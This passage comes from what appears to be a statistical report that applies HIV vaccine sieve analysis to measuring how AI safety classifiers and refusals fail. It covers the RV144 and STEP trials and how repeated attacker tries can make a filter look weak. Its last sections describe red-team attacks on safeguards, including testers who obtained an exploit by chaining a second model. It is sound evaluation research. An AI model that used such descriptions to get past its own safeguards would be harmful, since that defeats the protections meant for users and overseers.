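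The figure of 50 failures that need both repairs is an inference. All 250 attackers in A's fourth category succeed, so their outcomes don't show which of them met no safeguard. The figure assumes that uptake is as common in that category as in the other three, which is one of the model's conditions. Without that assumption, the same counts would fit any number of unguarded attackers in the fourth category from 0 to 250. As that number rises, the number of failures that complete coverage would prevent falls from 250 to 0, and p_s falls from 0.625 to 0. Pearce and Greenland illustrate the general problem with two people. One falls ill after either of two exposures, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes one of the two ill, and the exposures together make both ill. The results would be the same if each person reacted to a different exposure, with no overlap.

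"With uptake unchanged" is a further assumption, because one repair may affect the other. Ferguson and colleagues make a similar point about risk factors. A better diet also lowers blood pressure, so removing one risk factor can change the effect of removing the next. Here, a wider classifier might block more legitimate requests, which might lead some of the product's operators to switch it off. If that cut A's uptake from 80% to 75%, covering all four categories would leave 250 failures and prevent 150, not the 200 that p_s implies.

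### The same answer for a leaky safeguard

Safeguard D is always in force but stops only 80% of covered attempts, and it leaves the same number of failures in each category as A. The estimators use only those counts, so they give the same results as for A: an efficacy of 0.6, a p_s of 0.5, a p_2 of 0 and an uptake of 0.8, although D's real uptake is 1. The check on the model does not reveal this error, because D's efficacy exactly equals the bound.

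With one attempt per attacker, the formula for p_t estimates the chance that the safeguard stops an attack in a covered category, which is the uptake multiplied by the probability of blocking an attempt when the safeguard is in force. This product is 0.8 × 1 for A and 1 × 0.8 for D, and it would also be about 0.8 for a safeguard with 90% uptake that blocked 89% of covered attempts. Edlefsen made the same point in 2014 about leaky and all-or-none vaccines when everyone has exactly one exposure.

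The estimate of p_s holds up better. If D covered the fourth category as well as it covers the others, 50 attackers would get through in each, or 200 in all, so complete coverage would prevent half of D's failures. It would be wrong, however, to attribute the other half to incomplete uptake. D's three numbers are also 150, 200 and 50, but with a stronger filter in place of fuller deployment. Under A, the 50 are the particular attackers in the fourth category who met no safeguard, and they could be identified from records of where it was running. Under D, 50 is the number expected to get past the filter if it covered their category, and chance would determine which attackers did.

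An evaluator who can't rule out leaks should therefore report the second cause as "incomplete uptake or leaks". If the evaluator had records showing that the safeguard ran for all 1,000 attackers, an estimate of 0.8 for D would have to be the filter's blocking rate, and the second cause would be leaks. Without such records, the evaluator would need to see what happens when the same attackers try again.

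## What the division showed in two HIV vaccine trials

Edlefsen tried his method on two HIV vaccine trials, RV144 and STEP. In each, he sorted the infecting viruses by the amino acid (protein building block) at one position where earlier researchers had found a sieve effect.

### Position 169 in RV144

*Vaccination with ALVAC and AIDSVAX to Prevent HIV-1 Infection in Thailand* (Rerks-Ngarm, Pitisuttithum and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of 16,402 people aged 18 to 30 from two Thai provinces. Over about six months, half got a placebo and half got four injections of a canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, plus two booster injections of an HIV envelope protein. The investigators then tested everyone for HIV every six months for three years. Excluding seven people who already had HIV at the start, they counted 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 31.2%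 (confidence interval 1.1% to 52.1%). With those seven included, efficacy was 26.4% and the interval extended below zero.

Vaccinated people with more antibodies to a part of the envelope called V1/V2 had a lower risk of infection. Rolland, Edlefsen and colleagues (2012), in *Increased HIV-1 vaccine efficacy against viruses with genetic signatures in Env-V2*, therefore looked for a sieve effect there. Using virus sequences from 110 people infected with the subtype that caused most of the trial's infections, they tested 15 positions where antibodies seemed likely to bind. Efficacy differed significantly at two of them.

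| Virus compared with the vaccine | Infections, vaccine group | Infections, placebo group | Efficacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at position 169 | 30 | 57 | 48% | 18% to 66% |
| Different at position 169 | 14 | 9 | −55% | −258% to 33% |
| Same at position 181 | 40 | 48 | 17% | −26% to 45% |
| Different at position 181 | 4 | 18 | 78% | 35% to 93% |

As expected, the vaccine protected better against viruses that matched it at position 169, but at position 181 it protected better against viruses that did not match. One explanation Rolland and colleagues suggest is that position 181 only marks some other, unidentified feature of the virus.

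Edlefsen analysed position 169. The vaccine's strains of this subtype have the amino acid lysine (K) there, so he treated K as the targeted type.

| Amino acid at position 169 | K | Q | R | E | T | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine group | 30 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Placebo group | 57 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

K viruses caused 57/66, or 86.4%, of the infections in the placebo group and 30/44, or 68.2%, in the vaccine group. Sieve effect strength, the share of remaining infections that complete coverage would have prevented, is therefore

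p_s = 1 − 0.682/0.864 = 0.21

That is about nine of the 44 infections in the vaccine group. Edlefsen's Bayesian estimate is similar, with a most probable value of 0.24. He attributes the other three quarters or so of the vaccine group's infections to incomplete uptake. If the vaccine had covered every amino acid at this position, its efficacy would have equalled its uptake, which is 1 − 0.76 × 0.69, or 48%. Edlefsen rounds this to 50%. The actual efficacy was 31%.

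The efficacy against K viruses that Rolland and colleagues report is also 48%. This match is expected, because the model's estimate of uptake is the efficacy against the targeted type. The uptake estimate therefore has the same wide interval, from 18% to 66%. A standard approximation for the ratio of two shares gives an interval for p_s from 0.01 to 0.37, so the gap in coverage may have hardly mattered, or it may have accounted for more than a third of the remaining infections.

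### Why the p-values disagree

Edlefsen reports three very different p-values for position 169. Fisher's exact test gives 0.089, which would not usually count as evidence of a sieve effect. His two-phase likelihood ratio test gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ when he compares its statistic, 63.9, with a chi-squared distribution. When he instead shuffles the group labels 1,000 times, three of the shuffled datasets give a larger statistic, for a p-value of about 0.003.

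The three viruses with E, T or V may explain the tiny value. The two-phase test treats the placebo group's mix of viruses as exact, and nobody in that group had any of them. Under all-or-none protection, a vaccinated person would then have no chance of catching one, so a single case would make the statistic infinite. The statistic was finite, so the calculation must have given the absent types some small probability, although the paper does not explain how. A probability of about one in two million for each type would produce a statistic of 63.9.

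Other ways of calculating the test show how much the result depends on these three infections. The one-phase test estimates the mix of types from both groups, so it treats a type missing from 66 infections as rare, not impossible.

| Likelihood ratio test at position 169 | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase, six amino acids (Edlefsen) | 63.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Two-phase, K against all others | 9.5 | 0.002 |
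| One-phase, six amino acids | 8.5 | 0.004 |
| One-phase, K against all others | 5.2 | 0.02 |

The p-value of 0.004 is probably still too small. With six amino acids, fitting the some-or-none model also involves choosing which types the replacement infections belong to, and the chi-squared comparison doesn't account for that extra freedom. Fisher's test comparing K with all the other amino acids gives a p-value of 0.03.

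But the absent types do not explain the permutation result. In about 2% of random shuffles, all four R viruses would land in the vaccine group, leaving R absent from the placebo group and raising the statistic above the real value of 63.9. At least about 20 of the 1,000 shuffles should therefore have exceeded that value, but only three did. The program may have handled absent types differently in the shuffled data, or something else may have contributed to the statistic.

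The p-values that avoid this problem, from 0.02 to 0.09, are modest evidence of a sieve effect. They overstate the strength of that evidence somewhat, because Rolland and colleagues had used the same infections to pick position 169 from 15 positions. The table also seems to include someone who caught HIV from another participant, which violates the model's independence condition. Edlefsen's text gives 109 infections, but his counts add up to 110.

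### What "incomplete uptake" could mean in RV144

Even if the sieve effect is real, leaks rather than incomplete uptake could account for some or all of the other three quarters of the infections. Less than 1% of the placebo group became infected, and when infection is that rare, leaky and all-or-none vaccines give nearly the same results.

Blood tests do not settle whether the model's estimate of 48% uptake is right. Two weeks after the last injections, Rerks-Ngarm and colleagues found antibodies to the envelope protein in 140 of the 142 vaccinated people they tested. Six months after the last injections, only 31 of 157 had a T-cell response on their main test. If uptake means having the antibodies, it was about 99%, and most of the infections attributed to incomplete uptake must have another cause. If it means some rarer or stronger response, the trial did not identify which one.

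Protection may also have waned. Early in the trial, there were 12 infections in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group. After that, there were 39 and 44. The model assumes constant protection, so it would count people whose protection had worn off as having had no uptake. A later booster might help them, while a stronger first course might not.

The estimate of p_s also relies on an implausible number of replacement infections. The vaccine group had 27 fewer K infections than the placebo group and five more infections of other types. In the model, five of the 27 people who avoided a K virus later caught a different type, a replacement rate of 19%. But only about one in 900 people in the placebo group caught a non-K virus during the trial. Even if the 27 people were exposed to non-K viruses 20 times as often as average, the expected number of infections among them would be less than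 one.

The five extra infections are more likely due to chance, or to viruses that changed after infection. If there was no replacement, the overall reduction from 66 infections to 44 would imply a p_s of only 0.08, and complete coverage would raise efficacy against this subtype only from 33% to 39%.

Sorting the same 110 infections by position 181 gives a very different answer. If the vaccine targets viruses that differ from it there, p_s is 1 − (4/44)/(18/66), or 0.67, and incomplete coverage accounts for two thirds of the remaining infections. These counts fail the check described in the last section, because efficacy was 33% but the targeted viruses caused only 27% of the placebo group's infections. Even blocking all of them would have prevented too few infections. Chance could easily explain the shortfall. Still, an analyst who knew only about position 181 would have given the vaccine's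 designers nearly the opposite advice.

### Position 84 in STEP

The STEP trial enrolled 3,000 people in the Americas, the Caribbean and Australia. It tested a Merck vaccine that used a modified adenovirus to carry three HIV genes. The vaccine was meant to make the body produce T cells, which attack infected cells. Immunisation stopped after the first interim analysis showed that the vaccine neither prevented infection nor reduced the amount of virus in infected people.

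Rolland, Tovanabutra and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic impact of vaccination on breakthrough HIV-1 sequences from the Step trial*, compared viruses from 68 infected participants. The strongest difference was at position 84 of the Gag protein, the only position that remained significant after their strictest correction for multiple tests (p = 0.01). Edlefsen's counts for it are:

| Amino acid at position 84 | T (same as vaccine) | V | Total |
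|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine group | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Placebo group | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Here p_s is 1 − (8/39)/(17/26), or 0.69, with an approximate interval from 0.38 to 0.84. Edlefsen's Bayesian estimate peaks at 0.68. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.001, and none of his 1,000 shuffles matched the real statistic. His two-phase test gives 9.3 × 10⁻⁹, while the one-phase test gives 0.0002. Both amino acids occur in both groups, so absent types cannot distort these results.

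The sieve effect is therefore hard to doubt, but the model may not apply to it. The model's no-harm condition allows the vaccine to replace infections but not to add any. The estimated hazard ratio was about 1.5, meaning that vaccinated people became infected about one and a half times as fast as placebo recipients. With groups of equal size, the vaccine would have prevented nine of the 17 T infections. If V infections had replaced all nine, the vaccine group would have had 18 V infections, but it had 31, so replacement can't explain the other 13. Putting an efficacy of −50% into the estimators gives a replacement rate of 2.4, as if each prevented infection had led to more than two others.

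The extra infections might be due to chance, since the planned analysis found no statistically significant increase. But *Enhancement of viral escape in HIV-1 Nef by STEP vaccination* (2016) reports that later subgroup analyses indicated more infections among vaccinated participants who were uncircumcised or already had immunity to the adenovirus. Edlefsen set the efficacy to zero for his calculation and advised caution because the no-harm condition may not hold.

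Edlefsen suggests that the p_s of 0.68 here means that in about two thirds of the infected vaccine recipients, the virus escaped the immune response at this position when it otherwise would not have. With an efficacy of zero, this value would normally mean that complete coverage could have prevented about two thirds of the infections. But if the escape happened after infection, wider coverage might have prevented none.

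Rolland and colleagues found several signs that the virus escaped after infection. About a quarter of people in each group had more than one founding virus, so the vaccine did not seem to reduce how many viruses got in. The differences between the groups were also confined to the proteins in the vaccine. However, the team did not find significant evidence of the original and escaped forms together in the same person. Such a mixture might be expected if the virus was changing when they sampled it.

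Measured immune responses did not identify the people with uptake in this trial either. If they had, the sieve effect should have been stronger in people who responded to the vaccine. But when the team repeated its comparison using only vaccinated people who had followed the schedule and had a T-cell response at week eight, their viruses differed no more from the vaccine than those of vaccinated people overall. *MRKAd5 HIV-1 Gag/Pol/Nef Vaccine-Induced T-Cell Responses* (2012) also concluded that T-cell responses did not adequately predict that difference.

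### Later evidence on RV144

Laboratory work initially supported the idea that antibodies to V2 had blocked K viruses in RV144. *Advancing Toward HIV-1 Vaccine Efficacy through the Intersections of Immune Correlates* (2013) describes antibodies, isolated from vaccinated participants, that bind to a region of V2 centred on K169. *Evidence for Env-V2 sieve effect in breakthrough SIV MAC251 infections* (2012) found a similar sieve effect in rhesus monkeys given a vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. Viruses from vaccinated animals differed more from the vaccine in part of V2 (p ≤ 0.002), though not across the whole envelope protein.

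*Vaccine-induced Human Antibodies Specific for the Third Variable Region of HIV-1 gp120* (2014) added positions 307 and 317 as candidates. It estimated vaccine efficacy at 52% against viruses that matched the vaccine at position 307 and 85% against viruses that differed from it at position 317. Antibodies from vaccinated people reacted less strongly when the researchers replaced the amino acid at position 307 with ones more common in breakthrough viruses.

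A later search of the whole HIV genome, *Comprehensive Sieve Analysis of Breakthrough HIV-1 Sequences* (2015), weakened the statistical case for position 169. Five methods gave p-values for position 169 from 0.017 to 0.16. Neither it nor position 181 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the search tested 248 positions in the envelope protein alone.

*RV144 HIV-1 vaccination impacts post-infection antibody responses* (2020) tested how well antibodies from 9 vaccine and 14 placebo recipients neutralised each person's own virus. The responses were weak and did not differ significantly between the groups. Neutralisation tended to be stronger against K viruses (p = 0.074) and against viruses that differed from the vaccine at position 181 (p = 0.055). Both tendencies are consistent with the trial's results, but neither is statistically significant.

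The efficacy trial HVTN 702 tested a similar regimen adapted to the subtype common in South Africa. It stopped vaccinations in early 2020 because the vaccine was not preventing infections. HVTN 705, an efficacy trial of a mosaic vaccine in southern Africa, also found no significant protection overall. An analysis of antibodies in that trial suggested that women with the strongest responses to V1/V2 were protected. Estimated efficacy was 63% (interval −18% to 90%) just above a threshold that fewer than 10% of vaccinated women exceeded.

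Juraska and colleagues (2026) found no sieve effect in V1/V2 in HVTN 705, which gives that suggestion little support but doesn't refute it. Suppose K viruses cause 69% of infections in unvaccinated women, and a vaccine completely blocks them in 10% of recipients. K's share of infections among vaccinated women would fall only to about 67%, far too small a change to detect with 54 infections.

### What a correct division would tell designers

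If Edlefsen's model were right about RV144, it would mainly help decide what to improve first, and a team that could take on only one project should have worked on uptake. Based on the 44 infections in the vaccine group and 66 in the placebo group, uptake was 47% and efficacy was 33%. Covering every amino acid at position 169 would have raised efficacy to 47%, while extending the existing protection to every recipient would have raised it to 70%. Of the 44 infections in the vaccine group, better uptake alone would have prevented about 24 and wider coverage alone about nine. Preventing another ten or so would have required both (these counts are rounded).

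The division would not have shown that team how to do it. The remedy might be a larger dose or a different adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response), but the counts do not show which response protected people or why others lacked it. Widening coverage would also be difficult to plan, because "complete coverage" in this calculation means only that the amino acid at position 169 no longer matters. If K merely tends to accompany the feature that antibodies recognise, designers might add vaccine strains with Q and R at that position and gain nothing.

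The division also applies only to the viruses that RV144's participants encountered. *Features of Recently Transmitted HIV-1 Clade C Viruses that Impact Antibody Recognition* (2016) found K at position 169 in 86% of viruses from the trial's placebo group but only 69% of a panel of subtype C viruses. With the same 47% uptake and no replacement, a vaccine that targeted only K would be 41% effective against the first set and 33% effective against the second. Sieve effect strength would be twice as high for the second set, 0.22 instead of 0.11, and widening coverage would help more.

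For STEP, the designers first needed to know whether the vaccine had made some people more likely to catch HIV. They could not use the model to find out, because it assumes the vaccine does no harm.

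## How differences between subjects can pass for differences between types

The sieve effect at position 169 in RV144 may have come from differences between participants rather than between viruses. Suppose the vaccine was leaky and blocked the same share of exposures to every virus, but the participants at highest risk tended to be exposed to viruses without K at that position. A leaky vaccine fails most often in heavily exposed people, so their infections, mostly with viruses without K, would make up a larger share of infections in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. The vaccine would then appear to work better against viruses with K.

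Edlefsen described this problem in his 2014 paper on leaky vaccines. He thought it could easily arise in HIV trials, because a person's risk depends on the route of transmission, and different routes tend to carry different populations of virus.

### Who becomes infected despite a leaky vaccine

His argument starts with a vaccine that multiplies everyone's chance of infection at each exposure by the same number, η (eta). People differ in how often they have an exposure that would infect them without the vaccine. Some encounter the virus more often and others are more susceptible to it, but the argument works the same way for both. If these exposures occur at an average rate of λ (lambda) per trial, then

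share infected without the vaccine = 1 − exp(−λ)

share infected with the vaccine = 1 − exp(−ηλ)

When λ is small, the ratio of the second share to the first is close to η. As λ grows, this ratio rises towards 1, because almost everyone in both groups becomes infected after many exposures.

In Edlefsen's example, 5% of participants are at high risk, and the vaccine blocks half of exposures. Without the vaccine, 36% of high-risk people and 4% of low-risk people become infected, compared with 20% and 2% with it. Efficacy is therefore about 44% in the high-risk group and just under 50% in the low-risk group. High-risk people account for 32% of infections in the placebo group and 34% in the vaccine group.

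If high-risk people are exposed only to type 1 and low-risk people only to type 2, the efficacies in the two groups become the efficacies against the two types. The odds ratio for type 1 relative to type 2 is then 1.10, even though the vaccine blocks half of exposures to each.

The mix of people who remain uninfected also changes during the trial. High-risk people make up 5% of each group at the start. By the end, they make up 3.4% of those still uninfected in the placebo group and 4.1% in the vaccine group, because the vaccine has kept more of them uninfected. The hazard ratio, which compares the infection rates of people still uninfected in the two groups, therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.527. An analyst could mistake this rise for a small loss of protection.

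Edlefsen also varied the high-risk group's exposure. The last column of the table shows the false odds ratio, calculated with his formulas, if the two risk groups are exposed to entirely different types.

| High-risk exposure rate, λ | High-risk people infected, placebo group | All people infected, placebo group | Hazard ratio at end of trial | False odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | 36% | 5.6% | 0.53 | 1.10 |
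| 1 | 63% | 7.0% | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 8.5% | 0.78 | 1.62 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 8.8% | 0.54 | 1.97 |

The drift in the hazard ratio peaks at 55%, at a rate of about three, and shrinks at higher rates. At a rate of ten, nearly all the high-risk people in both groups are infected before the trial ends, so the people left to compare are almost all at low risk. The drift still happens, but earlier. About a third of the way through, the hazard ratio would be roughly 1.17, and a vaccine that halves everyone's risk at each exposure would look harmful. The false odds ratio keeps rising because it counts all infections since the start.

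### One try and five tries

A hypothetical AI example shows the same problem more starkly. A filter blocks a random 80% of attempts in every category. Two categories have 500 attackers each. Attackers in the first category try only once, while those in the second try up to five times and stop when they succeed. Without the filter, every attacker succeeds on the first try.

In the first category, 20% of attackers get past the filter. In the second, the share is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The next table also shows what the second share would be if those attackers tried once or up to twenty times.

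| Tries allowed in second category (invented) | Successes, first category | Successes, second category | Apparent efficacy, second category | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 336 | 33% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 494 | 1% | 4.9 |

A developer who saw only the middle row would probably conclude that the filter was weak in the second category and collect more training examples for it. The control arm would not reveal the mistake, because attackers who face no filter succeed at once, and so their persistence can't be observed.

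Edlefsen's division of failures would also be wrong. If the analyst treats the first category as the only targeted one, the five-try counts give a sieve effect strength of 0.54. That would mean wider coverage would prevent more than half of the failures, but the filter already covers everything. The check on the model catches this error, since efficacy is 0.56 and the model allows at most 0.40. With twenty tries, efficacy falls to 0.406, and the excess is small enough to be mistaken for chance.

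Persistence would not matter if the safeguard were all-or-none, so Edlefsen's 2012 model can allow people to differ in their total exposure.

### What failure times and types cannot separate

Edlefsen concludes that failure times and types alone generally cannot show whether protection differs between types or between people, unless everyone has the same risk. Even methods that use infection times have this problem, because they assume that catching type 2 is unrelated to a person's risk of type 1. But people who catch type 2 are more likely than average to be at high risk of infection in general, so those who remain are not a fair sample.

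Timing data can still help, because the hazard ratio for each type is correct at the very start of a trial, before infections have changed either group. In the AI example, first tries alone would show that the filter blocks 80% in both categories. But a vaccine trial has few infections at its start, and a later change in the hazard ratio could also mean that protection is waning. White and colleagues describe a trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S in Mozambique, where estimated efficacy against a first bout of illness was 29.9% in the first six months, 16.8% in months 21 to 33 and 11.8% in months 33 to 45. They point out that the decline could be real or could result from differences between the children.

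Edlefsen allows one exception, which is that the groups may differ in overall risk if they are all exposed to the types in the same proportions. Suppose high-risk people have eleven times as many exposures as low-risk people, but 60% of exposures are to type 1 in both groups. A leaky vaccine that protects equally against both types will still leave more high-risk people among the infected, but 60% of infections in each group will be of type 1. The trial will underestimate the vaccine's efficacy, but the odds ratio will still be correct.

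Perényi and Stensrud rely on a similar condition in their work on variants, although they let the proportions change over time. They note that the condition can fail if different variants are common in different regions and people's risk also differs by region. They also argue that even a correct comparison may mislead, because if some people meet only variant 1 and others only variant 2, unequal protection may reflect differences between the people rather than the variants.

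They illustrate their methods with an artificial dataset that imitates RV144. In it, the relative risk of infection with a virus matching the vaccine at position 169, divided by the relative risk for a mismatched virus, is 0.42. If differences in risk between people had created this effect, the ratio should move toward 1 among people with similar risk. Instead, it is 0.21 in the high-risk group and 0.81 in everyone else. This is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.05 to 0.96 and 0.23 to 2.86) and the data are artificial.

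The trial's low infection rate is a better reason to doubt the explanation. Only nine placebo recipients in the analysis of position 169 caught a virus without K there. Heavy exposure alone could have made a leaky vaccine fail much more often against those viruses only if the nine came from a tiny group in which most people caught HIV.

### How much it matters in practice

Edlefsen expected existing methods to be approximately unbiased for many or most leaky vaccines, and thought they probably kept their power to detect real sieve effects. He had shown that the existing proofs of unbiasedness do not cover people with unequal risk, though another proof might. Gilbert's simulations were also reassuring where infection was rare, but as Edlefsen pointed out, they gave everyone the same distribution of exposures.

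That limitation matters because infection can be rare overall but common in a small group. In every row of the table based on Edlefsen's example, fewer than 9% of placebo recipients become infected, a rate at which Gilbert considered the usual methods adequate. Yet the false odds ratio reaches almost 2. The table assumes the worst case, in which the risk groups share no types. If 80% of high-risk people's exposures and 20% of low-risk people's were to type 1, the odds ratio in the third row would be 1.3 instead of 1.6.

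Simulations of dengue trials in *Biased efficacy estimates in phase-III dengue vaccine trials due to heterogeneous exposure* suggest that uneven exposure can also lower ordinary efficacy estimates, by as much as 21% of the vaccine's true protection. Adding a frailty term, a random effect that represents each person's unmeasured risk, reduced the error. White and colleagues find that ignoring uneven responses to a vaccine makes it look better than it is, so a trial with both kinds of variation could err in either direction.

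Shao's 2017 thesis, which Edlefsen supervised, deals mainly with uneven responses to the vaccine. His general model includes a frailty term for each type, but the version he tested gives all unvaccinated people the same risk. It also treats a person's susceptibility to one type as unrelated to their susceptibility to another, whereas heavy exposure may raise the risk of several types together. Shao therefore answers the objection that a vaccine may not be leaky in everyone, but leaves Edlefsen's objection about exposure largely unanswered.

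The thesis also shows how little one can learn about how a vaccine works from a trial with few infections. When Shao fitted his model to the two dengue trials, the best fit for DENV-1 in Asia was complete immunity in 52% of vaccinated children and no protection in the rest. In Latin America, it was complete immunity in 14% and a 48% lower risk in the rest. The first fit is all-or-none and the second is mostly leaky, but the efficacy estimates were almost the same, at 52% and 55%.

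Repeated infections offer more information, because a person who is infected many times is probably heavily exposed or poorly protected. *Estimation of vaccine efficacy in a repeated measures study* compares several ways to use repeated infections when exposure or susceptibility varies, and Mehtälä and colleagues use them to estimate how protection varies between people. HIV trials record only a first infection, so they cannot use these methods. For HIV, *Vaccine sieve analysis on deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression* (2025) still builds on the older methods, extending them to cases where investigators may have misclassified the type of virus.

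For HIV, modelling exposures as Edlefsen called for would be mostly guesswork, because nobody records each exposure. Analysts would need to test how much their results depended on those guesses.

### When the evaluator logs every attempt

An AI evaluator can record each exposure. In the five-try example, a complete log would show 500 attempts in the first category. In the second, it would show 500 first tries, 400 second tries by the attackers the filter had blocked once, and 320, 256 and 205 third, fourth and fifth tries, for a total of about 1,681. Dividing successes by attempts gives 20% in both categories (100/500 and 336/1,681), so the apparent difference between them disappears.

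Vaccine researchers can get comparable data only by controlling exposure themselves. Langwig and colleagues did this in their two-strain experiment, where a trout's habits could not make it meet one strain more often than the other. Perényi and Stensrud note that researchers can do the same in a challenge trial, where they deliberately expose human volunteers to a pathogen, but that such trials are ethically difficult. An evaluator who runs test attacks on a model can control exposure much more easily, by giving every attacker the same number of tries in each category.

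Counting attempts does not remove differences in skill, however. Suppose another invented filter blocks 90% of attempts by novices and 50% of attempts by experts, whatever the category. The first category attracts 400 novices and 100 experts, and the second attracts 100 novices and 400 experts. On first tries, 90 attackers (18%) succeed in the first category and 210 (42%) in the second, so the filter again looks weaker in the second category when it isn't. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator has to compare novices with novices and experts with experts, or have the same people attack both categories.

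Skill also affects which attempts end up in the log, because experts tend to succeed early and stop while novices keep adding failures. If everyone in the second category could try up to five times, the success rate over all attempts would be about 36%, compared with 42% on first tries. Attackers may also learn from each refusal, which would raise later success rates. An evaluator who records the order of attempts can at least limit the comparison to first tries.

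### What deployment data leave unknown

A company that logs real traffic also has records of attempts, but they may leave out successful attacks, because an attack that gets past a classifier is often one that the classifier did not recognise as an attack. If the log in the five-try example kept only blocked attempts, it would contain 400 in the first category and about 1,345 in the second. The company would know that someone was trying hard in the second category, but not how often the filter failed in either. Logging can also fail along with the safeguard, as it did for Anthropic's contractor traffic.

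The company may not know who made the attempts either. One person who tries once from each of five accounts looks like five people, and several people may share an account. The company would still count the attempts correctly, but it could not tell whether they came from a few persistent attackers or many casual ones.

*Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (Stensrud and Smith, 2021) proves that, even without a record of exposure, a blinded randomised trial can estimate the relative risk among people who were exposed at least once. The only further requirement is that nobody can catch the disease without exposure. The absolute reduction in exposed people's risk is much less certain. In a trial of the Oxford Covid-19 vaccine, 0.9% of the vaccine group and 3.1% of the control group had fallen ill 80 days after the second dose. The relative risk among exposed people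 was about 0.30, but the absolute reduction could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 70 percentage points, depending on how many people had been exposed.

The filter's efficacy of 33% in the second category correctly measures how many of those attackers it stops, given how persistent they are. A company worried about harm would want to know that, but the figure does not measure how well the filter blocks an individual attempt.

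Stensrud and Smith's result also depends on the vaccine not changing who is exposed, a reasonable assumption when participants don't know what they received. But attackers usually know when a model has refused them. Some will give up and others will go to an unguarded product, so the safeguard can change behaviour that must stay constant for the comparison to be valid.

Ordinary deployment has no random assignment, so if a company compares customers who have a safeguard with customers who don't, the two groups could contain different kinds of attacker. *Heterogeneity in pre-vaccination population immunity can contribute to variability in vaccine effectiveness estimates* shows that differences between groups can distort a comparison even when vaccinated and unvaccinated people had the same average susceptibility before vaccination. In its simulations, when susceptibility varied more in one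 group than in the other, the estimated effectiveness could exceed the vaccine's true protection or fall below zero.

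## What the trial's terms stand for in an AI evaluation

A further search in December 2026 found no work that applies sieve analysis to AI safeguards. The mapping in this section was therefore made for this report, and several of the vaccine terms could stand for more than one thing.

Two recent papers come close to a sieve analysis. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many attack strategies an AI agent resists before one succeeds. It then uses a Cox model, a standard tool in medical trials, to analyze the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works given that the earlier ones failed. It compares attack languages within the same harmful goal, so differences in difficulty between goals can't distort its estimate of how much each language raises or lowers the risk. A sieve analysis would instead test whether a safeguard lowers the risk more in some languages than in others.

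*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) is closer in purpose. It criticises standard benchmarks for recording whether an attack succeeded but not which part of the defence failed, and proposes four checkpoints for locating the failure.

| Term | Vaccine trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A volunteer | An attacker, an account, a harmful goal or a conversation |
| Control arm | Volunteers who get a placebo | The same model without the safeguard |
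| Exposure | An encounter that would infect an unvaccinated person | An attempt that would succeed without the safeguard |
| Type | The variant of the virus | The subject matter, the language or the form of the attack |
| Uptake | The vaccine produced the relevant immune response | A classifier ran on that traffic, or refusal training took hold |
| Replacement failure | Infection with an untargeted variant after the vaccine prevented a targeted one | Success in an uncovered category after the safeguard blocked an attempt in a covered one |

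### Choosing the subject

An attacker is the closest match to a trial volunteer, because a blocked attacker can try again or choose another goal. But attackers are expensive to hire. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model for general release, describes a contractor that spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests. Those requests probably came from only a few people.

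Most benchmarks in effect treat the harmful goal as the trial subject. An evaluator can put the same goal through both arms, so the arms match exactly. But a goal on a fixed list can't turn into another goal when the safeguard blocks it, so replacement is impossible and the evaluation doesn't measure what persistent attackers would do.

An account is a natural choice when the safeguard depends on the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that refuses more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk and applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, uptake has failed, because the policy assigns the stricter limits to that user but they are not in force.

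Conversations are easy to count but fit the model badly as subjects. An attacker who opens a new conversation after a refusal is counted as a new subject, so a replacement failure looks like another attacker's first failure. The two conversations also violate the model's requirement that subjects be independent.

Harm can also extend beyond a single conversation. In four of the contractor's sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers got a working exploit only after a second, less capable model supplied critical steps. An evaluator might record four failures by following the attackers, but none by judging each conversation with Fable separately.

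### Which attempts count as exposures

A model may appear safe only because it can't do the harm, which is one reason *Mind the Mitigation Gap* gives for testing models with and without their safeguards. In Edlefsen's terms, a request that the unguarded model can't fulfil is not an exposure. Such requests can be common. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to plan its actions. Without a guardrail, about 48% of the attacks ended in the harm the attacker wanted, so more than half were not exposures.

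Language can have a similar effect. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), the language of the prompt affected how often models gave nonsensical or irrelevant answers. Those answers are harmless, but they should not be counted as successes of the safeguard.

Even with a control arm, an evaluator can't always tell whether a particular attempt was an exposure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated attack repeatedly against a model with no safeguard and recorded which harmful goals it achieved each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean that exactly the same goals succeeded. Whether an attempt succeeds without a safeguard therefore depends partly on chance, so an evaluator can use the control arm to estimate how many attempts in a group were exposures, but not to identify each one.

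"Without the safeguard" is also ambiguous when a model has several safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection working in layers. If the evaluator removes only the classifiers, an attack that the trained refusals still stop does not count as an exposure.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers off. The model gave a harmful response to 5.33% of them with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and to 0.47% with the consumer product's system prompt. The system prompt therefore had an efficacy of about 91%, but only about one request in nineteen counted as an exposure, because the model didn't respond harmfully to the rest even without the prompt.

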